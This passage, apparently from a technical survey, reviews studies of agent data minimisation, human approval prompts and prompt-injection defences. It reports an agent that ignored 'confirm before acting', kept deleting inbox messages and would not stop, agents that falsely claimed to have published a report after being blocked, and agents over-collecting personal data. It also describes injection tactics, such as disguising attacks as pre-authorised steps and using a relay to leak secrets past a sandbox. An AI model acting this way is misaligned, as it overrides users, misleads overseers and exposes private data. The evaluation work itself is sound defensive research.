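4. It tests versions in that order, adds new ones whenever one fails, and stops at the first that passes.

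For open-ended prompts, software puts the original details back into the chatbot's answer, and GPT-4o judges whether the result is as good as the answer to the full prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the chatbot has to answer correctly five times in a row.

A small language model ranks the versions by how much they reveal, comparing them in pairs. It agreed with human raters on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed with each other. The raters' agreement fell below that level on more than half of the pairs, so there is often no settled answer even about which version reveals more.

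Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 533 prompts for nine models. Of these, 315 came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. The other 218 were medical exam questions from MedQA and legal questions from CaseHOLD.

| Model | Conversations: redacted | Conversations: abstracted | Conversations: retained | Exam and legal questions: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
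| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

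GPT-5 could do without most of the personal details, while the smallest model needed most of them. The minimum data a task requires therefore depends partly on which model does it, and a limit that suits one model could leave another with too little data.

The figures for exam and legal questions are high partly because the researchers kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, answered correctly five times with the full text. Harder questions might need more of the details.

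The 85.7% is also weak evidence of how much a mediator could remove from outgoing calls. If a chatbot drafts a letter with a placeholder for the name, software on the user's side can put the name back. But a taxi firm that receives a placeholder instead of 12 Mill Road can't recover the address. The result applies better to what the agent's model reads, and supports using placeholders there, as in AOHP.

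### Asking a model what is necessary

Zhou and colleagues then asked the same models to decide directly how to treat each detail, without searching or testing the result. They compared these choices with the versions that the search had found for GPT-5. Oversharing was the most common outcome, and on MedQA it was nearly the only one. The models tended to abstract details that they could have redacted, even when told that redaction protects more.

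Some of the direct choices hid more than the search did and still gave a good answer, especially for the conversations. So the search doesn't always find the least data a task needs, and the models may overshare somewhat more than the comparison shows.

A mediator that asks a model "Is this necessary?" relies on the same kind of direct judgement. ToolMinimize has an optional step that asks GPT-4o such a question. This kind of mediator is likely to let too much through, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

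Testing would be more reliable than asking when the test does no harm. A mediator could send a weather service only the city and add the street if the service rejects the request, but it can't send a manager three versions of an email to see which one works. Searching for the least data a prompt needs also takes many model runs, which is too slow for a live call. An operator could run the search beforehand on typical tasks and turn the results into fixed rules for each tool. Zhou and colleagues would like model companies to supply each model with a predictor that estimates the data it needs.

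### Choosing between sources

An agent can often get the same fact from several places. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose the least intrusive source. In one task, an agent has to book a ride from an airport and has only the flight number. It can find the terminal by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page, or opening the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details.

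The researchers wrote 55 such tasks and ran them on five open-weight models, with 3,300 completed runs per model in each condition. The table shows how often the agents opened the confidential source, averaged over the models.

| Condition | Runs that used the confidential source |
|---|---|
| No privacy guidance | 30% |
| No guidance, urgent request | 30% |
| No guidance, user unavailable | 45% |
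| Instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 28.9% |
| A label on each source: minimal, low or extreme intrusiveness | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | 15% |

The labels had a larger effect when an instruction told the agents to act on them, and the instruction had little effect without the labels. Even with both, the agents opened a confidential source they didn't need in about one run in seven.

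OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b initially had a rate of 10%, much lower than the other models', because it usually asked the user. When the user was unavailable, its rate rose to 42%, close to the others'. An operator who tests an agent with a person present could therefore overestimate how careful it will be when it runs unattended.

Since the labels already rank the sources, the operator could enforce the ranking with ordinary code that blocks access to the travel account until the agent has tried the other two. That would work well in these tasks, where every source is correct and replies at once. But a real flight-tracking page may be out of date, and then the private account is the better source.

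### Taking too much from one source

Biéchy and colleagues describe *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) as a benchmark that gives a web agent personal information and measures how much of it the agent discloses unnecessarily while navigating websites.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined what data agents take in, and their tests included some newer models. They wrote 1,182 tasks and set the minimum data needed for each one in advance. They counted a piece of data as necessary only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it, which excluded data that merely helped to confirm an answer. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory values from a patient's record. It can request those two fields, or use `fields="*"` to get the whole record, including the patient's national identity number and home address.

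GPT-5.1 took in unnecessary personal data in 20.6% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.2%. A privacy instruction lowered these rates to 11.8% and 36.5%. Across the ten models, those that completed more tasks also tended to collect more, though GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of tasks with a fairly low rate of over-collection. The researchers designed every task to offer the agent something it didn't need, so these figures don't show how often agents over-collect in ordinary work. Both companies have since released newer models.

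The study also shows that an agent can later reveal unneeded data that stays in its context. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked a follow-up question aimed at the sensitive detail. When a model had collected too much, GPT-5.1 revealed the detail about four times in five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so slightly more often. A mediator that replaced `fields="*"` with the two laboratory fields would prevent this, because the model would never receive the rest of the record.

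Confidentiality warnings inside the data weren't enough to prevent disclosure. For five of the ten models, the follow-up question succeeded more often in tasks with such a warning than in tasks without one. The two groups contained different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the warnings increased disclosure. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that hides sensitive content from the agent unless the task needs it. The filter works on the structured description of a screen that an agent reads when it operates an app or a website.

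### When small disclosures add up

Even if each call contains only the data it needs, several calls together can reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, the agent might send the manager three messages over a few days, each at the user's request.

| Message | What the manager learns |
|---|---|
| "I'll be out on the afternoons of 15 October, 5 November and 26 November." | The user will be away every three weeks. |
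| "I'd like to work from home on the day after each of those." | The user may not feel well afterwards. |
| "Could we hold our 13:00 meeting on the 15th at the café on Mill Road?" | The user needs to be near Mill Road that afternoon. |

None of the messages mentions health, but a manager who looks up Mill Road will find a cancer hospital, and many courses of chemotherapy run in three-week cycles. ToolMinimize's formula would give each message a score of 0 because it counts only unnecessary items. Adding up the scores wouldn't help, since the total would still be 0.

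A session budget is a limit on how much an agent may disclose over a series of calls. The idea has a precise form in differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Each release has a measured privacy loss, written ε, and in the simplest accounting the losses add up:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ ≤ B

Once the total reaches the budget *B*, the database gives no more answers. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that this method was designed for data at rest and single releases, while an agent's task is a series of steps over live data. The method also depends on adding noise, which wouldn't work in an email because the manager needs the correct dates.

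A mediator could instead give each disclosed item a score, whether or not the item is necessary. With Li and Xu's sensitivity levels, the two messages about schedules would score 2 each and the location 3, for a total of 7. If the budget were 6, the mediator would hold the third message. But three messages arranging an ordinary sales meeting could also score 7, because the sum doesn't reflect what the messages imply together. A better test would consider everything that the recipient already has:

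D(earlier messages to the manager + new message) ≤ B

Here *D* has to measure what a reader could infer. Ordinary code can't do this, but a language model might. In PrivacyPeek, some tasks let agents collect harmless-looking evidence for a sensitive conclusion, such as purchases that suggest a pregnancy. When asked the follow-up question, agents gave the sensitive conclusion in 53% of these tasks on average, the highest rate of any task type. So models can often make such inferences, but this doesn't show that they are reliable enough to enforce a budget. *Minim* leaves privacy accounting over long interactions to future work.

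The budget also has to carry over between sessions, or an agent could stay within it by sending the three messages on different days. The mediator would need to keep a lasting record of what each recipient has learned, and that record would be sensitive too.

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the protections they surveyed, only information-flow control covers both leaks by combination and inference across sessions. In the example, provenance labels would help if the agent had read the dates and place from the calendar, because each message would then carry the calendar's restrictions. If the user had typed those details into the requests, the messages would have no label and the mediator would let them through.

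Long use also gives an agent more chances to make an outright mistake. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) reported that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models had access to stored data. Some increase is likely even if the model gets no worse, since an independent 1% risk per call gives a 39% chance of at least one leak in 50 calls. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models become worse at withholding information during long interactions. Tests of a single exchange therefore probably underestimate the risk.

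### When too little data is unsafe

Suppose the user gets a headache during chemotherapy and asks the agent what to take. The agent's question to a pharmacy's advice service mentions the chemotherapy, but a mediator that removes health data by default would send only "What can I take for a headache?" The service might then recommend ibuprofen, which can increase the risk of bleeding if chemotherapy has lowered the user's platelet count.

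This error is worse than a missing street address because it may go unnoticed. A taxi firm will ask for the address, but the pharmacy's answer looks complete. A mediator that tests a shorter request by checking for a sensible reply would accept that answer. Zhou and colleagues' search uses a better test for open-ended prompts. It compares the answer with one based on all the details, but a mediator can't do this without disclosing those details.

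AirGapAgent lets the user approve a missing field, but that doesn't help if the agent doesn't detect that a field is missing. For medical, legal or financial advice, an operator could list facts, such as current treatments and allergies, that the mediator must not remove without telling the user. The user could then choose to disclose the treatment or ask a doctor.

### Who may state the goal?

Every judgement of need depends on the stated goal. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email, which may or may not be appropriate depending partly on whether the goal is to clear out junk or to erase sensitive messages. Similarly, an agent that needs to read one calendar entry to book a taxi could justify reading the whole calendar by declaring that its goal is "organising the user's week".

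An agent has reasons to declare the broader goal even without an attacker, because extra data might help and a refusal would slow it down. A company may also have its own purposes. In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, the user asks only for a weekend trip, but the booking platform also turns on fare tracking and signs the user up for a newsletter. If the platform could state the goal, it could count the user's email address as necessary for the newsletter.

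Even when the mediator takes the goal from the user's request, the agent usually has to divide that goal into smaller ones. The mediator can accept a goal from the agent if it is narrower than the user's request and treat anything broader as a new request. Progent's solver can make this comparison for formal rules, but it can't prove that "find the user's usual hospital" falls within "book me a taxi to my appointment", so a language model or a person has to decide.

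For routine work inside an organisation, Zhang, Han and colleagues recommend that the workflow's owner decide the minimum data a task needs together with a privacy reviewer or domain expert, without input from the agent. The organisation can then enforce that decision with lists of permitted data sources and fields, and send unclear cases to a person. This suits a refund agent that does the same job every day. A personal assistant has no workflow owner, so its user has to decide.

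## When should a person approve a call, and does asking help?

The user may know things that a mediator doesn't, such as whether the manager has already heard about the chemotherapy. But asking the user helps only if the user reads the request and understands what it would do. Most of the evidence on whether people do both comes from coding agents, and much of it is discouraging.

### How a call waits for an answer

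*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's open-source agent CUGA holds calls for approval. The agent's model writes code that calls tools, and a mediator scans the code before it runs. If the code uses a tool that needs approval, the agent pauses until a person approves. In IBM's demonstration, an attacker rewords a harmful request to get past an earlier check, and the agent writes code to delete a database. The agent still pauses, because the pause depends on the tool in the code and not on the wording of the request.

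The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

When an agent pauses for approval, the person often sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show the script's contents.

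The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time, for example within AEGIS's five-minute wait. Operators can configure CUGA to approve calls automatically, but if a call runs whether or not anyone has looked at it, asking only delays it. Denying the call is safer for the email to the manager, which the agent can save as a draft. Denying the taxi call could leave a patient without a ride, so the mediator should ask early and try a second way of reaching the user before giving up.

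### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it reported that users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if the other 3% deserved refusal. But many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

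Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in a test environment, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

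| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers added little to what the classifier caught. Letting either one stop a command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. Part of the drop could also come from which testers reach 50 prompts, since they may be the ones who approve everything quickly.

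The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but the experiment's design probably exaggerates it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. A developer whose own work was at risk might check more carefully. The experiment also measured only misses, so judging auto mode also requires its false-block rate, which Anthropic had put at 0.4% in March.

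Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was using the experiment to justify a change to its product. It designed the experiment to compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, so the result provides little evidence about an engineer who reviews three changes to a production system in a week.

### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had flagged

Anthropic also looked at real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

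At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own work, but it is harder to interpret. Users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes, but Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

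### What independent studies found

In Yan's experiment, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent doing everyday tasks such as email and travel. Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which the agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Each participant worked with one of three designs.

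| Design | Unrequested actions stopped | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks the person about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for, so participants had reason to stay alert. A coding agent's user may see dozens of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. The two studies suggest that people can review a few clear requests reasonably well, but they differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

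In the third design, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Yan expected these rules to give people more control, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first design. The study doesn't establish why. The groups also weren't fully random, because Yan assigned later participants only to this group after recruitment fell short.

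In the second design, asking the user let necessary work continue but also let through actions that went beyond the tasks. The model referred ten actions to the user, including all seven that the tasks didn't call for. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the mediator had denied all ten instead, it would have stopped every unrequested action but also three of the eleven necessary ones.

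However, some of those approvals may have been what people wanted. At least 84% in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while fewer than half let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Users can welcome an action that goes beyond their request, and only they can say whether they do.

Approval fatigue seems to affect even developers who are careful and know the risks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was almost as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and heavier use didn't explain that difference. All these figures are self-reported.

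Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secret files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, which most permission prompts do not.

### Predicting the user's answer

A mediator could also ask less by learning from earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), using data from 205 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data it wanted to share with a tool, they chose between "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" and "never share".

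The researchers then built a program to predict these choices in two steps:

1. It looks for people who have answered similarly and notes what they decided about the same kind of request. It keeps only the predictions it is confident about.
2. It gives these to a language model, along with the user's own past answers, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. The model predicts "share" or "don't share" and rates its confidence.

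The program predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. When it acted only on high-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive given that participants chose to share in 69.3% of the test decisions, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right that often. With no past answers from the user, the program was right 66.9% of the time. With answers to one to four earlier requests, it was right 77.7% of the time, so the benefit does come from knowing the individual user.

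The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time", which was more than half of them. People hadn't settled on a rule in those cases, and predictions would probably be least reliable there.

The program would have shared 15.2% of the data that users never wanted to share, or about 350 of 2,319 decisions, and withheld 14.8% of the data that they were always happy to share. Wrongly sharing data can do more harm than wrongly withholding it. A withheld address means another prompt or a failed booking, but a diagnosis sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. It would therefore make sense to require more confidence for sharing than for withholding, and never to share health data automatically. The program's error rates also varied widely by type of data. It withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases in which users would have shared them.

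A program that correctly predicts what a user would approve can still make a poor decision. All but 3% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. When they mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A program that learns from such answers learns to over-share too. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. For example, if a tired user approved 50 emails without reading them, those approvals don't show that the user wanted the emails sent.

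### Settings that users choose in advance

The Privacy Preference Controls that Kochar and colleagues proposed in late 2026 let users state directly whether an agent may run on their device, what data it may collect, what anyone may do with that data afterwards, whether the agent may stay once the task is done, and which decisions it may make alone.

The last of these replaces some approval prompts. In the weekend-trip prototype, the agent also has to buy a non-refundable ticket and send passport details to the airline. The user decides for each type of action whether the agent may go ahead or must ask. Where the user hasn't decided, the agent must ask, and if it can't reach the user, it declines the action. Under the booking platform's own default settings, four of the six actions would have run without the user's approval.

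In another prototype, a platform adds an email-sending tool six months after the user signed up. The tool stays off until the user approves it, because the original consent didn't cover it.

These are open-source demonstrations, and existing products offer much less. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products and found that only six let users refuse to have the company's staff read their data. Just 40% of the settings they found stated what happens if the user does nothing.

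The researchers didn't test the controls with users, and they accept that more settings could end up like cookie banners. Yan's results add to that worry, because people who mostly choose "ask" will still get most of the prompts. A company that receives the user's preferences also has to honour them, and the user often can't check whether it does.

### Asking less often

The taxi request involves three calls. How often the user has to answer depends on what triggers a question.

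| When the mediator asks | Questions for the taxi request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every call | Three | The user may approve the email without reading it |
| Before risky kinds of call | Two, for the taxi (spending) and the email (sending) | A harmless email prompts the same question as a harmful one |
| Once, for the whole plan | One | The plan may not include the email's final wording |
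| Only for exceptions | None, or one if the email mentions the diagnosis | The mediator may wrongly treat a call as routine |

Asking for approval based on a call's risk class is the easiest method to build, but the classes have to be narrow, since a class like "send or publish" covers nearly everything an assistant does for its user. The software must also put each tool in the right class. When Yan tested a language model on this, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

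Approving plans seems to suit the problems people notice. The developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. A plan often reveals a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests people do engage with plans, though many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a perceived danger.

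A plan can't settle everything in advance, because the agent may not yet have read the calendar or written the email. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. For the taxi request, the user could approve the plan and then see the email only if it said more than "I'll be out that afternoon".

That would be asking by exception, which makes each question more likely to concern a harmful call. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, ten of them harmful, a mediator that asks about every call asks about a harmful one once in 1,000 questions. Suppose it instead asks only about calls it flags as suspicious, and it flags nine of the ten harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones. It then asks about 109 questions, and one in 12 concerns a harmful call, so a person has far more reason to read them.

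*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated a version of this. Fixed rules already blocked forbidden calls, but 23.1% of attacks still succeeded within the rules, for example by putting a malicious link in a permitted email. When the mediator also sent permitted calls influenced by untrusted data to a reviewer, the share of successful attacks fell to 8.7%, with about 0.57 questions per harmless task. In a further test, cutting the number of questions by about a third did not increase the harm. But the reviewer was also simulated, with an assumed level of care. The same design would be much less effective with a person who stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

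On this evidence, a mediator should ask the user only about calls that could do lasting harm and that depend on something only the user knows. If a rule can decide a call, the mediator should apply it and save the user's attention for other calls. If the mediator is confident that a call is harmful, it should deny the call and let the user overrule it, because people approve too many of the calls they are asked about.

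### A poor request and a better one

Suppose the agent has written the long version of the email, and the mediator holds it. Many current prompts look something like this:

```
The agent wants to use send_email

{"to": "manager@example.com",
 "subject": "Thursday afternoon",
 "body": "I'll be out on Thursday after..."}

[Allow]   [Always allow send_email]   [Deny]
```

The tool and recipient are what the user expected, and the text is cut off before the word "chemotherapy", so a user in a hurry will probably click "Allow". "Always allow" is worse, because it also approves every later email to anyone. "Deny" keeps the diagnosis private but leaves the manager uninformed.

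A better request puts the decision in front of the user:

```
This email tells your manager about your treatment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell their manager that they'll be out on Thursday afternoon. The agent drafts a message to manager@example.com that says, "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon for chemotherapy with Dr Okafor at Riverside Cancer Hospital." The approval request shows the user the recipient, the purpose and the full text. It also lists the treatment, doctor and hospital as details from the user's calendar that they didn't ask to share, and includes a shorter version, "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon."

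You can't take the email back once it is sent.

[Send the shorter email]   [Send the full email]   [Don't send]

If you don't answer by 17:00 on Wednesday, the email stays
in your drafts and you'll get a reminder.
```

The heading states the consequence, which the user would otherwise have to work out from the call's arguments. The purpose comes from the user's request, not the agent's account of it. The "Extra" line, like a diff, shows exactly what is in question. Choosing the shorter email lets the user keep the diagnosis private and still get the task done. The warning follows the advice of Salerno and colleagues to make clear whether an action can be undone.

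They also recommend distinguishing between when a user refuses one action and when they refuse a whole approach. After the user chooses the shorter email, the mediator could offer a rule such as "never mention my health in emails to work". This rule is narrower than "always allow" or "never send", and it would let the mediator handle later cases without asking again.

None of these studies compared two wordings of the same request, so we don't know how much the better version would help. The better version takes longer to read, so it is unsuitable for dozens of calls a day. It also displays the diagnosis, so a notification on a locked phone or a shared screen should show only that an email is waiting for approval.

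If the shorter email clearly does what the user wanted, the mediator can send it without asking and tell the user what it left out. It is worth asking when the extra detail might have a purpose, for example if the employer needs a medical reason to grant paid leave.

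## What do published tests show about resistance to attack and lost work?

An operator who lets a mediator decide most calls without asking anyone needs to know how often it will be wrong. In many published tests, the mediator reportedly stopped nearly every attack, and in some it stopped them all. Whether these results would hold in real use depends largely on how the researchers chose the attacks and what they counted as stopping one.

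### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, the attacks stay the same whatever defence is in place. For example, AgentDojo includes a hand-written injected message that researchers can use against any mediator. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries an attack on the defended agent, sees whether it worked, and revises it before trying again. Real attackers can often do this too, since anyone who can email the user once can email them again.

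*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptive testing. Over six rounds, a language model reviews the results of earlier attacks and writes a new one. It receives only whether each attack succeeded, with no information about which defence is in place. Adaptive tests have generally shown that earlier claims about defences were too optimistic. Ma and colleagues found this for many of the ten defences they tested, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive testing roughly doubled the average success rate of the best attack on one small model.

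Filters that look for suspicious text did badly because an attacker can reword the text. They were weakest when the user's request made the agent's actions depend on outside content, as in "do the tasks on my TODO list", because an attacker can then write the injection as an ordinary task. Defences that limit the agent's actions or track its data held up better. If a rule forbids emailing strangers unless the user's task calls for it, a more persuasive injection won't change that rule.

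Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent independently with a small open model. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then disguised the attacks as routine, pre-authorised steps to fool the model that updates Progent's policy, and 2.6% succeeded. But they acknowledge that the disguise may have made the injections less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate may reflect weaker attacks rather than a strong defence. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on this approach, so it isn't neutral.

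*RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to resist injections, reports a similar problem. The researchers ran a program that learns to write better attacks, but it never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. They don't treat that failure as evidence of resistance, and they limit their claims to fixed attacks.

### What zero successful attacks can show

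The mediator in *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules, stopped the attack in all 288 runs of a fixed test. Suppose each run is an independent trial in which the attack succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a 5% chance of this result is the 95% upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 288 runs, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.0%, so the mediator could still let through about one such attack in 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a bound of 0.57% for zero successes in 520 trials. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

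But the runs are rarely independent. The 288 runs were 144 combinations of task and attack, each run twice. If the second run always gave the same result as the first, there were only 144 trials and the bound is 2.1%. Attacks with similar wording also tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 carry only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. In an adaptive attack, an expert may send a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, but together they count as one trial.

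Even a tight bound on the rate of successful attacks applies only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur points out that zero successes in a test put no limit on the rate in real use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use.

An attack success rate of zero can also have a cause other than the defence. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, no attack succeeded in the office workspace with or without Progent, so those runs provide no evidence about Progent. In the run they examined, the small model read the injected instruction but just answered the user's question.

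Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found worse cases on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks. In some runs, the model's server rejected every request, and the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%. They also examined a warning added to the agent's prompt. For the agent that the warning seemed to protect most, 69% of the attacks counted as stopped ended without the agent making any tool call. A test should therefore report how often the agent made any tool calls.

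### When one check overrides another

*Where Agent Defenses Fail*, from November 2026, shows how combining two checks can remove the protection that one of them gave. A coding agent must upload a status report to an approved service. A guard checks each proposed call, and a sandbox with no network access confines whatever runs. The sandbox would block the upload, so a relay outside it sends any web request the guard has approved. In the attack, text in the project's files tells the agent to include a secret in the upload.

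| Action | What the guard can inspect | What the sandbox can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the call | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the call | Whether that location allows changes |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the full content | The network destination |

The guard's rule checked only the upload's destination, which was the approved service, even though the guard could also read the content. The sandbox alone would have blocked the request, but with the relay in place, the guard's approval overrode the sandbox's refusal, and the upload went through with the secret in it.

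The researchers measured harm by checking the files and what the receiving servers got, not the guard's or sandbox's logs. They ran every task twice in each arrangement, first with a small set of tasks and then with a larger one.

| Arrangement | Harmful attack runs, small set | Harmless runs completed, small set | Harmful attack runs, large set | Harmless runs completed, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
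| No guard or sandbox | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and relay | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check on content | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. The relay allowed those uploads again, but it also allowed the leaks. The content check refused any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. It appeared to work perfectly on the small set, but on the large set an agent leaked a secret by sending the value without the rest of its line.

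In a later test, the researchers limited the relay to a list of exact messages. This blocked both attack runs. It also blocked both harmless runs, because the agent had typed the symbols for a line break instead of an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the report. A less strict list allowed the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks, but this was also tested in only two runs of each.

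The researchers report problems with their own measurements. Their leak-detection program missed three secrets that agents had sent in encoded form. Two of those had got past the guard, so the first results overstated how well the guard worked. A follow-up tested a different guard that used a language model as a judge. The judge failed to give a usable verdict in 12 of 80 runs, and a replay suggested that it had reached its text limit before answering. The guard blocked those calls, and the researchers left the runs unscored. With that guard alone, 4 of the 8 scored attack runs were harmful, but another 4 were unscored, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 8 of 12.

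The zeros in the table are weak evidence too. The 95% upper bound is 19% for 0 of 14 and 8% for 0 of 36, even before allowing for repeated tasks. None of the attacks were adapted to the defence, and some never worked even with no defence in place.

### What small error rates add up to

The calculations here are illustrations that combine the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026 (0.4% false blocks and 17% misses) with assumed numbers of calls.

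Suppose a session has 200 harmless calls and the mediator's errors are independent. The chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

So more than half of such sessions would have an interruption, although the mediator is right about 99.6% of harmless calls.

Now suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 calls:

| | Number | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 100 | 83 | 17 |
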